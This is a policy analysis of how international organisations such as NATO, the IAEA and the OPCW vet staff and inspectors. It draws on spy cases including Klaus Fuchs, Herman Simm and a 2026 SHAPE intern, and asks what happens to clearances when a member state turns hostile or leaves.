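Under a system known as safeguards, IAEA inspectors verify that governments are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. To do this, they learn the layout of plants and the amount and location of the material inside. A spy on the staff could pass commercial secrets to a competitor or tell a hostile government where to aim an attack.

The agency's main defence is to limit what its staff learn. Under the standard safeguards agreement, which dates from the early 1970s, it may ask only for the minimum information it needs. It may share details about a country's facilities with its governing board and with staff who need them for their safeguards duties, but only as far as necessary. If a state regards a plant's design as especially sensitive, it can keep the documents on its own premises and let inspectors examine them there. An inspector who was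 a spy could still report what she remembered, but there would be no copy in Vienna to steal.

The IAEA's Statute forbids staff to disclose industrial secrets or other confidential information learned through their work. The Additional Protocol, a 1997 model agreement that gives inspectors wider access, commits the agency to a strict confidentiality regime, which its board approves and periodically reviews. The regime must include conditions of employment that protect confidential information and procedures for dealing with breaches. The Protocol also lets states arrange "managed access", for instance by shrouding equipment that an inspector has no reason to see.

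### How a state refuses an inspector

The IAEA must designate an inspector for a particular state before she can inspect there, and the state can object. Under the standard agreement, the director general sends the state her name, nationality, qualifications and grade, and the state has 30 days to accept or reject her. Under the Additional Protocol, she counts as accepted unless the state rejects her within three months. A state can also ask the agency to withdraw a designation later.

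A state can reject a proposed IAEA inspector without giving a reason, so it can refuse someone solely because of their nationality. The agency then proposes someone else. If a state's repeated refusals obstruct inspections, the director general can refer the matter to the agency's board.

Here the state whose secrets are at risk holds the veto, whereas at NATO and the Commission it belongs to the state that knows the employee. This works well when a government is hostile to one fellow member but on good terms with the rest, a case that clearances handle badly. If the analyst were an inspector from such a country, the targeted state could keep her out of its plants while she went on working everywhere else, and nobody would have to decide whether her government had defected.

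But the state with the most to hide has the same veto. In September 2023 Iran withdrew the designation of several inspectors. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, said this removed about a third of the core group of the agency's most experienced inspectors for Iran. He condemned the step as disproportionate but acknowledged that the safeguards agreement formally permitted it. The IAEA could not restore those inspectors without Iran's consent.

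A state's refusal of an inspector also bars her only from inspections on its territory. It does not in itself stop her from working on the state's data in Vienna, where need-to-know and the agency's own judgement of its staff protect that data.

### The OPCW's notice to the state concerned

The OPCW, which enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention (1993), partly addresses the problem of desk staff. Under the treaty's annex on protecting confidential information, it must notify a member state at least 30 days before giving an employee access to confidential information about activities in that state. The treaty's term for this is "clearance", but it is an access authorisation, because the OPCW grants it and the parent state has no formal part in it.

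The annex gives the notified state time to protest but no express right to block the employee. States can, however, veto inspectors. A state can reject a proposed inspector in writing within 30 days of acknowledging the list of names. It can also object later to an inspector it had accepted, and the objection takes effect 30 days after the OPCW receives it. Once a state has received notice of an inspection, it may not seek to remove any of the designated inspectors on the team.

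OPCW employees also sign individual secrecy agreements, which cover their employment and the five years after it. A formal description of each post specifies what confidential information, if any, its holder needs. If someone leaks, the director-general can impose disciplinary measures and, in serious cases, waive the person's immunity so that a national court can try them. The OPCW cannot prosecute anyone, so the threat of prosecution depends on a state being willing to bring a case. A defecting member is unlikely to prosecute a citizen who leaked on its behalf.

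### The four arrangements compared

In the table, "the state concerned" means the state whose plants or information are at stake, which is usually not the employee's parent state.

| | NATO | European Commission | IAEA | OPCW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who investigates | Parent state | Parent state | The IAEA, through reference and background checks | The treaty requires no national investigation |
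| Who decides on access | NATO, within the limits of the clearance | The Commission, after a favourable national finding | The IAEA; for inspections, with the consent of the state concerned | The OPCW, after notifying the state concerned |
| Who can refuse | Parent state or NATO | Parent state or the Commission | The IAEA; for inspectors, also the state concerned | The OPCW; for inspectors, also the state concerned |
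| Who can revoke | The parent state revokes the clearance; NATO can withhold information | The parent state, by confirming adverse information; the Commission's power to act alone is unclear | The IAEA; the state concerned can have an inspector's designation withdrawn | The OPCW; the state concerned can object to an inspector at 30 days' notice |
| What the organisation sees of the file | A one-page confirmation without findings | An overall assessment, and any clarification that national law allows | The results of its own checks; no national file | No national file under the treaty |

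## How members check one another's vetting, and the spies who passed it

NATO accepts a clearance without seeing the file behind it. It can do this because its 32 members have agreed on minimum standards for vetting, let NATO officials inspect their security systems, and expect new members to build such systems before they join. These safeguards cover how a state vets people, so NATO cannot use them to check whether the state reached the right answer about any one person.

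Governments have made vetting mistakes in good faith. Britain vouched for a Soviet spy on the wartime atomic bomb project, and Estonia put a Russian spy in charge of protecting its defence secrets. In July 2026 Belgian police arrested a Canadian intern at NATO's military headquarters on suspicion of spying, which she denies.

### Klaus Fuchs

Before NATO existed, the allies on the atomic bomb project relied on each other's vetting in much the same way. Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist and Communist Party member, fled to Britain in 1933. The next year, the German consulate in Bristol told the local police that he was a communist. MI5 had that report on file in 1941, when the physicist Rudolf Peierls recruited Fuchs for Britain's atomic research. The government badly needed theoretical physicists and let him start. Later that year he began passing secrets to Soviet intelligence.

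Nazi officials had strong reasons to lie about a refugee, and MI5 gave their report little weight, but it was true. An organisation that ignores everything a hostile government reports about its own citizens will sometimes ignore a correct warning.

Fuchs became a British subject in 1942 and went to the United States at the end of 1943 with a group of British scientists. The Americans did not investigate him. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, had asked the British for an assurance that they had vetted their people, and had received one. Groves later wrote that accepting Fuchs was a mistake, but that he did not see how he could have avoided it without insulting his main ally.

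From August 1944 to June 1946, Fuchs worked at Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bomb, and gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of the plutonium weapon. He then led the theoretical physics division at Harwell, Britain's atomic research centre. MI5 looked into him again after he moved there and left him in his post.

American codebreakers exposed Fuchs in 1949, when they deciphered wartime Soviet telegrams that drew on his work. Neither the American nor the British government wanted to reveal the codebreaking in court, so the British needed a confession. An MI5 interrogator obtained one in January 1950, and a London court sentenced Fuchs to 14 years in prison that March. He had spied for about eight years, and British vetting had passed him more than once.

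Fuchs was a foreigner when he started working for an allied government. NATO now has a rule for such employees. The member that employs them must vet them as rigorously as it would a NATO citizen, be willing to share similar secrets of its own with their home country, and have enough legal authority over them to hold them to account. Even then, they may not see atomic information. A similar rule would have delayed Fuchs by little more than a year, until he became British.

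### How active investigation became the standard

British vetting in the 1940s mostly meant looking up a name in MI5's files, and the person passed if the files contained nothing serious. Officials called this negative vetting. In positive vetting, investigators inquire into a person's background, habits and associates.

The United States introduced a loyalty programme for federal employees in 1947 and pressed its allies to actively investigate their own people. British officials resisted for several years. Many found the American methods distasteful and doubted that they worked. They preferred lighter checks backed by stricter penalties for leaking. Because of this disagreement, the early versions of NATO's security policy had no rules on positive vetting.

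Fuchs's conviction weakened the British position. In 1950, a committee of officials recommended positive vetting for a small number of highly sensitive posts. In May 1951, the diplomats Guy Burgess and Donald Maclean, both Soviet agents, fled the country. The American government made it clear that Britain would get information on nuclear weapons only if it adopted positive vetting, and in 1952 Britain gave in. Its government conceded that the policy was alien to British practice, but argued that state security had to come before individual rights.

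NATO's members agreed on a fuller security policy in 1955, and American military planners led the drafting. The 1964 edition required "unquestioned loyalty" and a character that cast no doubt on a person's trustworthiness. A reasonable doubt on either point was enough to end a clearance. The policy covered all sensitive information throughout a member's government, on the grounds that members had an interest in one another's secrets. Canada had feared that it would give NATO's security officials too much influence over national policy, and Italy had foreseen constitutional difficulties, but the members did not narrow it.

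In 2000 the Council of the EU committed to meeting NATO's security requirements so that the two organisations could exchange secrets. In March 2001 it adopted security rules that closely followed NATO's.

All this set only a minimum, and national practice above it still varies. NATO keeps a supporting document that lists the differences, such as which members can issue an interim clearance and how far in advance each one needs a renewal request.

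### What NATO inspects

In 1955 the members gave overall responsibility for coordinating security to NATO's Security Bureau, the forerunner of the NATO Office of Security. The office advises national authorities and periodically inspects national systems to check that they protect NATO information adequately. National authorities must report possible breaches to the office.

Members do much of the direct checking themselves. The 1964 policy required each member to have a national security organisation with the power to inspect any ministry or agency that held NATO documents, and to investigate leaks. NATO's inspectors then looked at how well that organisation did its work.

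NATO does not publish its inspection reports, so outsiders have to infer from the rules what an inspector could check. An inspector looking at vetting would presumably ask whether the national authority can search police and security records, whether its questionnaire covers the required number of years, and whether it interviews referees for the highest clearances. Members must also keep a record of each clearance with its level, date and period of validity. By comparing those records with the confirmations sent to NATO, an inspector could discover that an authority had confirmed a clearance it never granted. An inspector could also look at the share of applicants the authority refuses, since a very low share suggests either very good applicants or careless investigators.

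Under the personnel directive, inspectors cannot overturn a national decision about an individual, and the NATO Office of Security has no right to read the underlying file. A government might show visiting inspectors some sample files, but it would probably have to remove anything that exposed an intelligence source, and a few well-kept files would be weak evidence about the rest.

If inspectors had visited the analyst's parent state in 2024, the year after she joined NATO, they might have found a sound law, trained investigators and orderly records, and correctly concluded that the system met the standard. But if the official who handled her case had skipped the interviews because he knew her father, the inspectors would almost certainly have missed this.

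The NATO Office of Security receives some information about individuals. Security offices must periodically send it their records of interim clearances, provisional appointments and interpreters without the right clearance, so it can see whether anyone is overusing these exceptions. No similar rule covers people with ordinary clearances, who are the great majority.

Members also learn about one another's vetting by taking part in it. The 2024 annual report of the Czech national security authority (NBÚ), *Zpráva o činnosti Národního bezpečnostního úřadu za rok 2024* (2025), describes regular work with its NATO and EU counterparts, including carrying out steps in vetting cases and recognising clearances. An office that often asks another for records learns how promptly and fully the other responds. This may be a better test of a national system than an occasional inspection, although nobody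 outside the two offices sees the result.

Formal cooperation can be slow even between allies. In August 2021 France asked to amend its agreement with the Czech Republic on exchanging classified information, because France had reduced its classification levels from three to two. The Czech security authority, NBÚ, sent a counter-proposal and several reminders, but at the end of 2024 it was still waiting for an answer. The Czech agreements with Sweden and Belgium also needed revision because those countries had changed their levels too.

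### Preparing new members

NATO has most influence over a country's vetting before the country joins. In April 1999 it told aspiring members that they would need adequate safeguards for NATO's most sensitive information. Governments across central and eastern Europe hurried to pass secrecy laws before the Prague summit of November 2002, where NATO would decide which countries to invite.

In April 2001 Romania's Constitutional Court struck down a first secrecy law on procedural grounds. A year later, a colonel in the Romanian Intelligence Service went to a Senate committee that was considering a new bill. According to a Bucharest newspaper, he warned the senators of signals from Brussels that NATO might become critical of Romania unless they passed the bill, in any version, by 16 April. The senators quickly approved the text that the lower house had already passed.

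NATO was interested in Romania's personnel as well as its laws. The Associated Press reported in March 2002 that NATO officials wanted Romania to keep some former communists out of intelligence posts, and that Romania intended to refuse clearances to security staff with anti-Western attitudes. Romania received its invitation in Prague and joined in 2004. Before accession, NATO could press a government about whole categories of people, but the personnel directive gives it no power to do this with a member.

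Bulgaria passed its own law in 2002 because, according to *What does NATO expect?* (2003), an article in the newspaper Dnevnik, NATO had made such a law a condition of joining. The foreign minister, Solomon Pasi, said that NATO officials had praised the law as the best that any applicant had adopted.

Critics in these countries could not easily tell how much of the new legislation NATO required. The alliance's security policy was unclassified, but NATO kept it from the public and refused a request for a copy in February 2002. A government could therefore pass a harsher law than NATO required and blame NATO for it. This is harder now because NATO has allowed its members to publish many of the rules it revised in 2020 and 2021, and NBÚ has put them on its website.

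An applicant needs trained investigators, reliable files and trustworthy people to run the office, all of which take longer to put in place than a law. In the former communist states, many of the experienced officials had served the old regime. Existing members help applicants prepare. NBÚ, for example, advises countries that hope to join NATO or the EU, mostly in the Balkans, including Bosnia and Herzegovina, Kosovo and Serbia. Once a country has joined NATO, the alliance can still inspect and advise, but it can no longer withhold an invitation.

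### Herman Simm

Estonia went through the same preparation and joined NATO in March 2004. Herman Simm, then head of security at its defence ministry, had been spying for Russia since 1995. His department handled clearances, and he represented Estonia in its dealings with NATO on protecting secrets, including with the officials who were helping it build a system to keep spies out.

Simm had served in the Soviet-era police and led Estonia's national police for a time after independence. He joined the defence ministry in 1995, the same year Russia's foreign intelligence service recruited him. The Estonian authorities cleared him for the work. He ran the security department until 2006 and stayed on as an adviser, so he had access to Estonian secrets for about 13 years, more than four of them after Estonia joined NATO.

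The Estonian security police arrested Simm in September 2008, with help from allied services. Published accounts of the first clue differ, but some trace it to another country, where an official reported a recruitment attempt by Simm's Russian handler. An Estonian court convicted Simm of treason in February 2009 and sentenced him to twelve and a half years in prison.

Estonia's leaders were loyal to the alliance throughout, and they prosecuted Simm openly. But while he ran the office, NATO relied on a Russian agent to say who in Estonia could be trusted. He was well placed to help another agent through vetting or to tell Russia which officials had debts, and an inspection of Estonia's procedures would probably have revealed neither. A government that had changed sides could do the same on a larger scale.

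### The intern at SHAPE

The accused in the most recent case is far more junior. She is a Canadian of Chinese origin in her thirties who was an intern at the Supreme Headquarters Allied Powers Europe (SHAPE), NATO's military headquarters near the Belgian city of Mons. Canada's intelligence service, CSIS, and its federal police, the RCMP, vetted her before NATO hired her, according to *Spy charges against Canadian intern at NATO triggers ‘cascade of issues’* (Trinh, 2026). She began a six-month internship in July 2025, and SHAPE renewed it for six more at the start of 2026. A security source told Reuters that she worked in the IT department.

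SHAPE's own security staff reported their suspicions about an intern to Belgium's military intelligence service, which made its own inquiries and passed the file to the federal prosecutor. According to an investigation by Le Soir and other newspapers, summarised in The Brussels Times' *Suspected NATO spy placed under house arrest in Belgium as prosecutors appeal* (2026), the staff were worried because she seemed excessively curious, gave colleagues contradictory accounts of her frequent trips abroad, and turned up in restricted and secluded parts of the base. None of this proves espionage, since an intern who was merely nosy and private might behave in the same way.

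On 23 July 2026, police raided an intern's home and her workplace inside SHAPE, NATO's military headquarters in Belgium, and detained her the next day, according to ABC News' *Intern arrested in Belgium on suspicion of spying inside NATO military headquarters* (2026). Prosecutors suspect her of spying for a third country, which they have not named, and of belonging to a criminal organisation. Two anonymous sources told Reuters that the Belgian authorities suspect China. The Chinese embassy in Brussels points out that no authority has publicly tied her to China, The Brussels Times reports.

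Belgian courts have so far ruled only on her detention during the investigation, not on whether she spied. An appeals court extended her detention by a month at the end of August, according to The Brussels Times' *SHAPE intern suspected of spying remains in custody* (2026). On 25 November another court ordered her release under electronic monitoring, but prosecutors appealed. She was to stay in jail until a court decided the appeal, with a hearing due in early December, according to The News International's *NATO intern suspected of spying remains in Belgian jail pending appeal* (2026).

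If the accusation is true, she had about a year to spy. A SHAPE spokesperson said there was no evidence that the case had compromised NATO's operational readiness, command structure or missions. Press reports do not give her clearance level, so it is hard to judge how much she could have read.

Canada's public safety minister, Gary Anandasangaree, promised to keep examining the country's security screening. Officials would also look into whether the Canadian woman facing espionage allegations in Belgium had worked for any Canadian agency, according to CP24's *Minister says espionage allegations against Canadian in Belgium are 'quite serious'* (2026).

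Roger Hilton, an analyst at the think tank GLOBSEC, asked in Trinh's report whether NATO would now have to screen interns again after Canada had approved them. The personnel directive does not provide for a second screening. Hilton's own screening for a basic NATO clearance took more than six months, longer than the intern's first placement. An organisation that wants interns will be tempted to settle for lighter checks, and would then have to limit what the interns can access.

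Hilton also warned that a foreign service may place someone early in their career and leave them alone for years, until they hold a senior post. Vetting would find little on such a recruit, who might not yet have done anything wrong.

### Who noticed first

| Person | Post | Vetted by | Length of access | Source of the first suspicion | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs | Physicist on the British and American bomb projects | Britain | About 8 years of spying | American codebreakers | Confessed; 14 years in prison |
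| Herman Simm | Head of security at Estonia's defence ministry | Estonia | About 13 years | Disputed; possibly an official in another country | Convicted of treason; 12½ years in prison |
| SHAPE intern | Intern, reportedly in IT | Canada | About 1 year | SHAPE's security staff | Accused; denies the allegations |

In two of these cases, and perhaps in all three, someone other than the parent state first suspected the person. The same seems to have happened at Northwood, where NATO began investigating the Spanish officer before Spain did. This is not very surprising, because a vetting office looks closely at someone only once in several years, and mainly at records from the home country. Colleagues see the person every day, and an ally may be reading the other side's messages.

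A suspicion still has to reach a government that can act on it. Britain obtained Fuchs's confession and tried him, and Estonia did the same with Simm. Belgium could act against the intern because she lived and worked there. If Fuchs had been back in a country that wanted to protect him, the American decryptions would have identified him, but nobody could have arrested him.

### Why these cases give no failure rate

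Nobody can calculate how many spies pass vetting for every 100,000 people cleared, because NATO publishes no total for clearance holders and the share of spies among them who are ever caught is unknown.

Estimates of how often vetting fails depend heavily on the share of spies who are caught. Suppose 100,000 people hold clearances and the authorities have caught five spies among them. If they catch every spy, the failure rate is five in 100,000. If they catch one in ten, there have been 50 spies, and the rate is ten times higher. The five known cases can't show which rate is correct.

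Detection can also take years. Simm was active for 13 years before his arrest, so a spy who passed vetting in 2020 might not be discovered until the 2030s. Some cases never become public, because a government may quietly move a suspect to other work rather than reveal its evidence in court. Successes are even less visible, because an authority that turns away a would-be spy often cannot tell that it has done so.

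The number of vetting failures depends on whether the count includes people recruited after they were cleared. Fuchs was a communist before anyone vetted him, and MI5 had a report of it, so his case was a failure of investigation or judgement. If a foreign service recruits someone five years after an honest and thorough investigation, the investigators did not miss anything, and only aftercare, not a better questionnaire, could catch her. If the intern is acquitted, her case will not be a failure of vetting in either sense.

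The number of known spies is a poor guide to which member's clearances deserve trust. Estonia found Simm, tried him in its own courts and published the verdict. A country with weaker counter-intelligence might never have caught him, and its record would then look better than Estonia's.

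## What a hostile government can do with the clearances it issued

In 2026 NATO still holds the one-page confirmation that the analyst's government sent when it cleared her, but the other members no longer trust that government.

The analyst's form depends on five things from her government. The government originally found that NATO could trust her, promised to report any bad news about her, and can revoke her clearance. It also keeps the private file on her debts, health and relationships, and has legal power over her, her family and whatever she owns in her home country. All five can fail once the government is hostile, and NATO can replace some more easily than others.

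### The original finding

An honest finding remains evidence about the analyst, but only up to the date of the vetting. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) analyses 209 Americans who had committed espionage or related offences. It reports that 138 of them held clearances when they began, even though the government that issued those clearances wanted to keep spies out. Another 62 held none, and the status of the other nine is unknown.

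If a government had already changed sides when it cleared an official, the clearance is no evidence that she can be trusted, because the government may have recruited her first and then encouraged her to apply. Cuban intelligence recruited an American graduate student, Marta Rita Velazquez, in 1983, six years before she began working for a series of US government agencies. She recruited a fellow student, Ana Montes, who became the top Cuba specialist at the US Defense Intelligence Agency and spied for Cuba for 17 years, Herbig reports. Cuba had to get its recruits past American investigators, whereas a member state that has changed sides would itself investigate any agent it wanted to place at NATO.

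NATO would therefore want to know when the government turned hostile. The government must have decided to help the rival before the first proven leak. NATO could treat clearances issued in the few years before that leak as doubtful, but it would be guessing how many years to include.

### Bad news that never arrives

A friendly government sends NATO no report if it hears nothing bad about the analyst, but a hostile government also sends none if it knows she is meeting the rival's intelligence officers. Three years without a report were therefore some evidence in her favour before the defection, but are almost no evidence after it.

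NATO depends partly on staff to report suspicious approaches, and many people don't. MITRE's *Economic Espionage* describes an experiment in which the American research organisation sent employees three simulated recruitment messages, each more explicit than the last and all adapted from messages that foreign adversaries had used. No more than 39% of employees reported them.

An approach from the analyst's own government would be harder to recognise. If a diplomat from her embassy invites her to lunch and asks how the alliance sees some problem, she may think she is helping an ally. Recruiters sometimes create this impression on purpose. Tai-Shen Kuo, a businessman who spied for China, told a Pentagon weapons analyst named Gregg Bergersen that his information would go to Taiwan. Bergersen believed him, according to Herbig, and handed over secrets about American arms sales to Taiwan. A defecting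 member that has kept its seat at NATO doesn't need a cover story like Kuo's, because it can ask in its own name and pass the answers on.

### The power to revoke

The government can also withdraw the analyst's clearance with a short letter. It might want to give her post to someone more obedient, or to punish her for criticising the new leadership or telling somebody about the leak. Whatever the motive, NATO must cut off her access, and she may lose her job.

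Governments can also recall their people, as Turkey did with officers in NATO posts after the failed coup of 2016. But a recall works only on people the government employs, while revoking a clearance also affects the organisation's direct employees, who may not have worked for their government in decades.

A hostile government may gain more from threatening to withdraw a clearance than from withdrawing it. An official could tell a NATO analyst that her renewal looks difficult, and that a few conversations about her work would help. If she has a mortgage and children at school in Brussels, she has a lot to lose by refusing. NATO would see nothing unusual, because her clearance would stay valid as long as she cooperated.

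### The private file

Governments rarely disclose what vetting files contain, but a theft in the United States gave the public a fairly good idea. In June 2015 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) discovered that intruders had stolen records from its databases of background investigations for federal agencies. OPM's *Background Investigations Incident FAQs* (2015) put the number of people affected at 21.5 million. Of these, 19.7 million had applied for an investigation, and most of the rest were applicants' spouses or partners. OPM had discovered a separate theft of personnel records that April, and the two thefts together affected 22.1 million people.

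The investigation records covered where people had lived, studied and worked, and their criminal and financial histories. Some forms also asked about mental health treatment, illegal drug use, countries visited and the people the applicant knew there. Some files included investigators' notes of interviews. The intruders also took the usernames and passwords that applicants had used to fill in the forms. That September, *Statement by OPM Press Secretary Sam Schumach on Background Investigations Incident* (Schumach, 2015) raised the number of people whose fingerprints were stolen from about 1.1 million to about 5.6 million.

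The official total of 21.5 million counts only the people whose Social Security numbers were in the stolen records. Applicants had also named parents, siblings, other relatives and close friends without giving their numbers, so the files must have described many more people. These relatives and friends had not asked for a clearance. OPM judged that their details were mostly available in public directories. That may be true of their addresses, but directories do not show who is a relative or close friend of someone with access to secrets.

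The House Oversight Committee's *The OPM Data Breach* (2016) attributes the theft to a foreign adversary. The committee's Republican majority concluded that adversaries held "some of the most intimate and embarrassing details" of the lives of trusted Americans, according to the Washington Examiner's *House Republicans Say Lack of 'Cyber Hygiene' Led to OPM Hack*. In July 2015 OPM had no information suggesting that the data had been misused, but the theft had been discovered only weeks earlier, and an intelligence service has little reason to use such material quickly.

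A defecting member already has files like these on its own citizens. It can keep them after the clearances expire and ask the investigators who wrote them what they left out. OPM offered the people affected at least three years of credit monitoring, which helps against identity theft. Nothing similar would help the analyst, because her government wouldn't be using her file for financial fraud.

The obvious use of such a file is blackmail. Normally, telling the vetting authority about an affair or a debt protects the applicant, because nobody can then threaten to reveal it to the authority. But NATO receives only the confirmation form. If the analyst told her government's investigators about a past addiction, NATO may never have heard of it, and her government can threaten to reveal it. She could prevent this by telling NATO first, if she trusted NATO not to remove her.

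Still, the file may be more useful for choosing whom to pay than whom to coerce. Money was the sole or main motive for 102 of the 209 offenders in Herbig's study, and coercion for only five. Kuo had to befriend Bergersen before he could pay for Bergersen's gambling in Las Vegas, but a government with a vetting file could look up which of its citizens at NATO had money troubles.

### Family and property

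An analyst may have parents and a flat in her home country. Her government can open a tax investigation, freeze her bank account, refuse to renew her passport or dismiss her brother from a state job. These actions can all look lawful, even if she has done nothing wrong.

Communist governments in Eastern Europe used relatives in this way. Coercion played some part in the cases of seven Americans who began spying between 1947 and 1979, two who began in the 1980s and two who began since 1990. Herbig attributes the decline partly to the end of the Iron Curtain, which had trapped relatives whom governments could threaten, and partly to the growing acceptance of homosexuality, which made blackmail over it less effective. Underreporting probably does not explain the low numbers, since a spy on trial has every reason to claim that someone forced him.

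That is mildly reassuring, but these offenders were Americans, and most Americans with clearances had no close family under a hostile government, whereas nearly all citizens of a defecting member do. Their situation is more like an East European émigré's in the 1950s than a typical American clearance holder's today.

NATO can judge this exposure without her government's help. It can ask the analyst where her parents live and what she owns at home, and for most staff it could easily do a rough check of the answers. From these answers NATO can learn who is vulnerable, but not whether the government has made threats or how the person would respond.

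### Two opposite errors

A hostile government can mislead an organisation by vouching for its own spy, who then stays in post with a valid clearance. It can also force out someone loyal to the organisation by revoking their clearance.

NATO can use the need-to-know rule to limit the damage when a hostile government clears someone it should have refused. It has much less defence when the government wrongly denies someone clearance, because NATO's rules, like the Commission's, let the organisation be stricter than the parent state but not more lenient.

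An organisation does best to treat a hostile state's revocation of a clearance as a reason to investigate, because such a state's warnings can be true, as the German report on Fuchs was. Taking a revocation as proof of loyalty, on the theory that the state only removes people it cannot control, would let the state make its own agent look loyal by denouncing them.

With enough time, a hostile government could replace its more independent citizens in the organisation with compliant ones, by withdrawing the clearances of the former one by one and clearing the latter. The organisation's control over hiring limits this for direct employees. For seconded officials, the government proposes the candidates, so the change could be quick.

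### Loyal to whom?

NATO's standard requires loyalty, but each parent state investigates its own applicants, and its investigators naturally look for loyalty to their own country. They worry about applicants who have foreign relatives, own foreign property or have spent long periods abroad. They worry less about an applicant whose whole family lives in the country, who did her military service and who has never shown much interest in living elsewhere.

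After the state defects, the ties abroad that once counted against an employee make her less vulnerable to its pressure. An employee with no such ties has the most relatives within her government's reach and the fewest places to go if she refuses its requests. A colleague with a foreign husband and a second passport can more easily say no. A vetting officer who applied the old criteria again in 2026 would therefore favour the employee who is easier to pressure. Some of the people who would now be safest may not be on the staff, because the state refused them clearance.

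The two loyalties do not always conflict. A patriot may be appalled that her country's new leaders serve a rival, and an officer who swore to uphold a constitution may feel no duty to the people who overthrew it. Vetting also tries to select for honesty and care with documents, which are useful to any employer. But some people with two loyalties see no need to choose between them. Ben-Ami Kadish, an American engineer who gave Israel classified documents between 1979 and 1985 and took no money, told the judge he had believed he was helping Israel without harming the United States. If an ally's government asks the analyst for help, she could think much the same, so an investigator needs to ask what she would do if her government and NATO wanted different things. There is little reason to include that question in the usual questionnaire when the two are allies.

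### An illustrative example with 200 staff

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose an organisation has 200 cleared staff from one member state. When that state was loyal, 1 applicant in 1,000 was hostile, meaning ready to pass secrets to a rival. Vetting rejected 60% of the hostile applicants and 5% of the honest ones.

Out of 100,000 applicants, 100 would be hostile, and 40 of those would pass, along with about 94,900 honest applicants. About 1 in 2,400 people with clearances would then be hostile. Among the 200 staff, that is 0.08 hostile people on average, or about one across twelve organisations of this size.

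The state then changes sides and recruits or coerces 5% of the 200. There are now 10 hostile staff, and everyone's clearance papers are unchanged. The organisation could keep everyone, dismiss everyone, or re-vet them all. Re-vetting might be as accurate as the original vetting, or it might be much worse at finding hostile staff, because the best records are in the defecting state, whose government will not hand them over or may falsify them. The last row of the table shows the result if this cuts detection from 60% to 20%.

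| Response | Hostile staff removed | Hostile staff left | Honest staff removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everyone | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Dismiss everyone | 10 | 0 | 190 |
| Re-vet with the original accuracy | 6 | 4 | 9 or 10 |
| Re-vet with detection at 20% | 2 | 8 | 9 or 10 |

Dismissing everyone is the only response that leaves no hostile staff from that state, and it removes 19 honest people for each hostile one. Many of the 190 would have to go home, where the hostile government could question them about what they remember. Any spies that government had recruited from other nationalities would also remain in the organisation.

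Re-vetting is much gentler, but it is unlikely to find everyone. Even with a 60% chance of catching each spy, the chance of catching all 10 is less than 1%, assuming the cases are independent. Missing one matters because a single well-placed spy can do serious damage, as Simm did in Estonia.

### Which assumptions matter

The quality of the original vetting hardly affects the result. Even if it had been perfect, the organisation would still have 10 hostile staff after the state recruited them. If 1 applicant in 100 had been hostile instead of 1 in 1,000, the organisation would still have started with fewer than one hostile employee on average. Both figures assume that the state vetted honestly. A state that had turned hostile earlier could have placed as many agents as it could get through the hiring process.

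The result depends mostly on the assumption that the state recruits or coerces 5% of these staff. At 1%, there would be two hostile staff, and re-vetting with the original accuracy would catch about one of them while wrongly removing about 10 honest people. At 20%, there would be 40, and re-vetting would catch 24 while wrongly removing eight. An organisation might reasonably re-vet everyone at 20% but hesitate at 1%.

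The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) explains why. A screening test's mistakes depend on its accuracy, on how much suspicion counts as a failure, and on how common the problem is among the people tested. The council illustrated this with 10,000 employees, 10 of whom are spies. According to The Vindicator's *Are Polygraphs Lying?*, a lie-detector test sensitive enough to catch eight of the spies would also fail 1,606 loyal employees, or about 200 for each spy caught, compared with fewer than two in the 200-person example. Some of the difference arises because the lie-detector test fails loyal people more often, but most of it arises because spies are 50 times more common in the 200-person example. An investigation that would be wasteful in an ordinary year may therefore be worth doing after a defection.

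Nobody has good evidence for the 5% figure, or for any other. *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement* (Carnegie Mellon University, 2017) found that outsiders had recruited or induced 14% of the insiders studied. Herbig found that 41% of the American espionage offenders who began after 1990 had been recruited. But these are shares of people already known to have done wrong. The example needs the share of all cleared staff who would agree to spy, or give in, when their own government approached them.

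The accuracy of re-vetting is also uncertain. Someone who spies because her mother is in danger may have sound finances and a clean record, so the usual checks could miss her even with every file available. If investigators respond to missing records by failing more people, they will catch more hostile staff but also remove more honest staff, who cannot get their records from home either.

### Most of the staff may stay loyal

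The 5% may also be far too high. An analyst who has spent years in Brussels has a contract, colleagues and friends there, and perhaps a low opinion of the people now running her country. Foreign birth alone is a poor sign of espionage. Nowrasteh (2021), in *Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration*, counted 1,485 identified spies on American soil from 1990 to 2019, including commercial spies. Only 890 were foreign-born, in a country with tens of millions of foreign-born residents. The comparison has limits, because it leaves out undetected spies and most of those residents had no secrets that a foreign government would want.

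Trying to recruit many people is also risky for the government. If each person it approached had a 39% chance of reporting it, the highest rate consistent with the MITRE experiment, the chance that at least one of 10 people would report it would be over 99%. Even if each had only a 10% chance of reporting it, the chance would be about two in three. Journalists, for instance, learned of Hungary's reported attempts to recruit its citizens in Brussels. A cautious government would probably approach only two or three people who looked promising in its files.

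In that case, nearly all of the 200 would be as trustworthy as before, and the organisation would lose many good people by treating them as suspects. It would also discourage the colleagues best placed to notice an approach, since they know the language and the embassy staff. But the government could still put pressure on loyal employees through their parents. The analyst might readily report the first lunch invitation and still not know what to do when her father is arrested.

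## What the rules say about a clearance when its issuing state leaves

Suppose NATO has renewed the analyst's contract, and in December 2026 her government gives formal notice that it is leaving the alliance. Her clearance runs until 2030. The treaties between the members contain a good deal about the documents her government has already received, but almost nothing about someone in her position.

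### NATO's security agreement

NATO's *Agreement between the Parties to the North Atlantic Treaty for the Security of Information* (1997) commits members to protect one another's secrets. Under Article 9, a member can withdraw by writing to the US government, which holds the treaty and must inform the others. The withdrawal takes effect one year after the notice arrives and does not affect "obligations already contracted" or rights that the parties had already acquired.

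Article 9 doesn't list the obligations that survive, but they presumably include the main promises about information. A member must safeguard the information it receives, keep its classification and use it only for the alliance's purposes. It may not pass the information to anyone outside NATO without the originator's consent. A government that left in December 2027 would therefore still have to protect a document it received in 2020. But the agreement does not require a departing state to return or destroy its copies, and it provides no court or penalty for breaches. A friendly government would probably comply anyway, but one that has been passing documents to a rival was already breaking these promises as a member.

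During the year of notice, the departing state remains a full party, and its national security authority can keep issuing clearances. The other members can immediately stop sending it documents, because the agreement obliges them to protect information but does not oblige them to share it.

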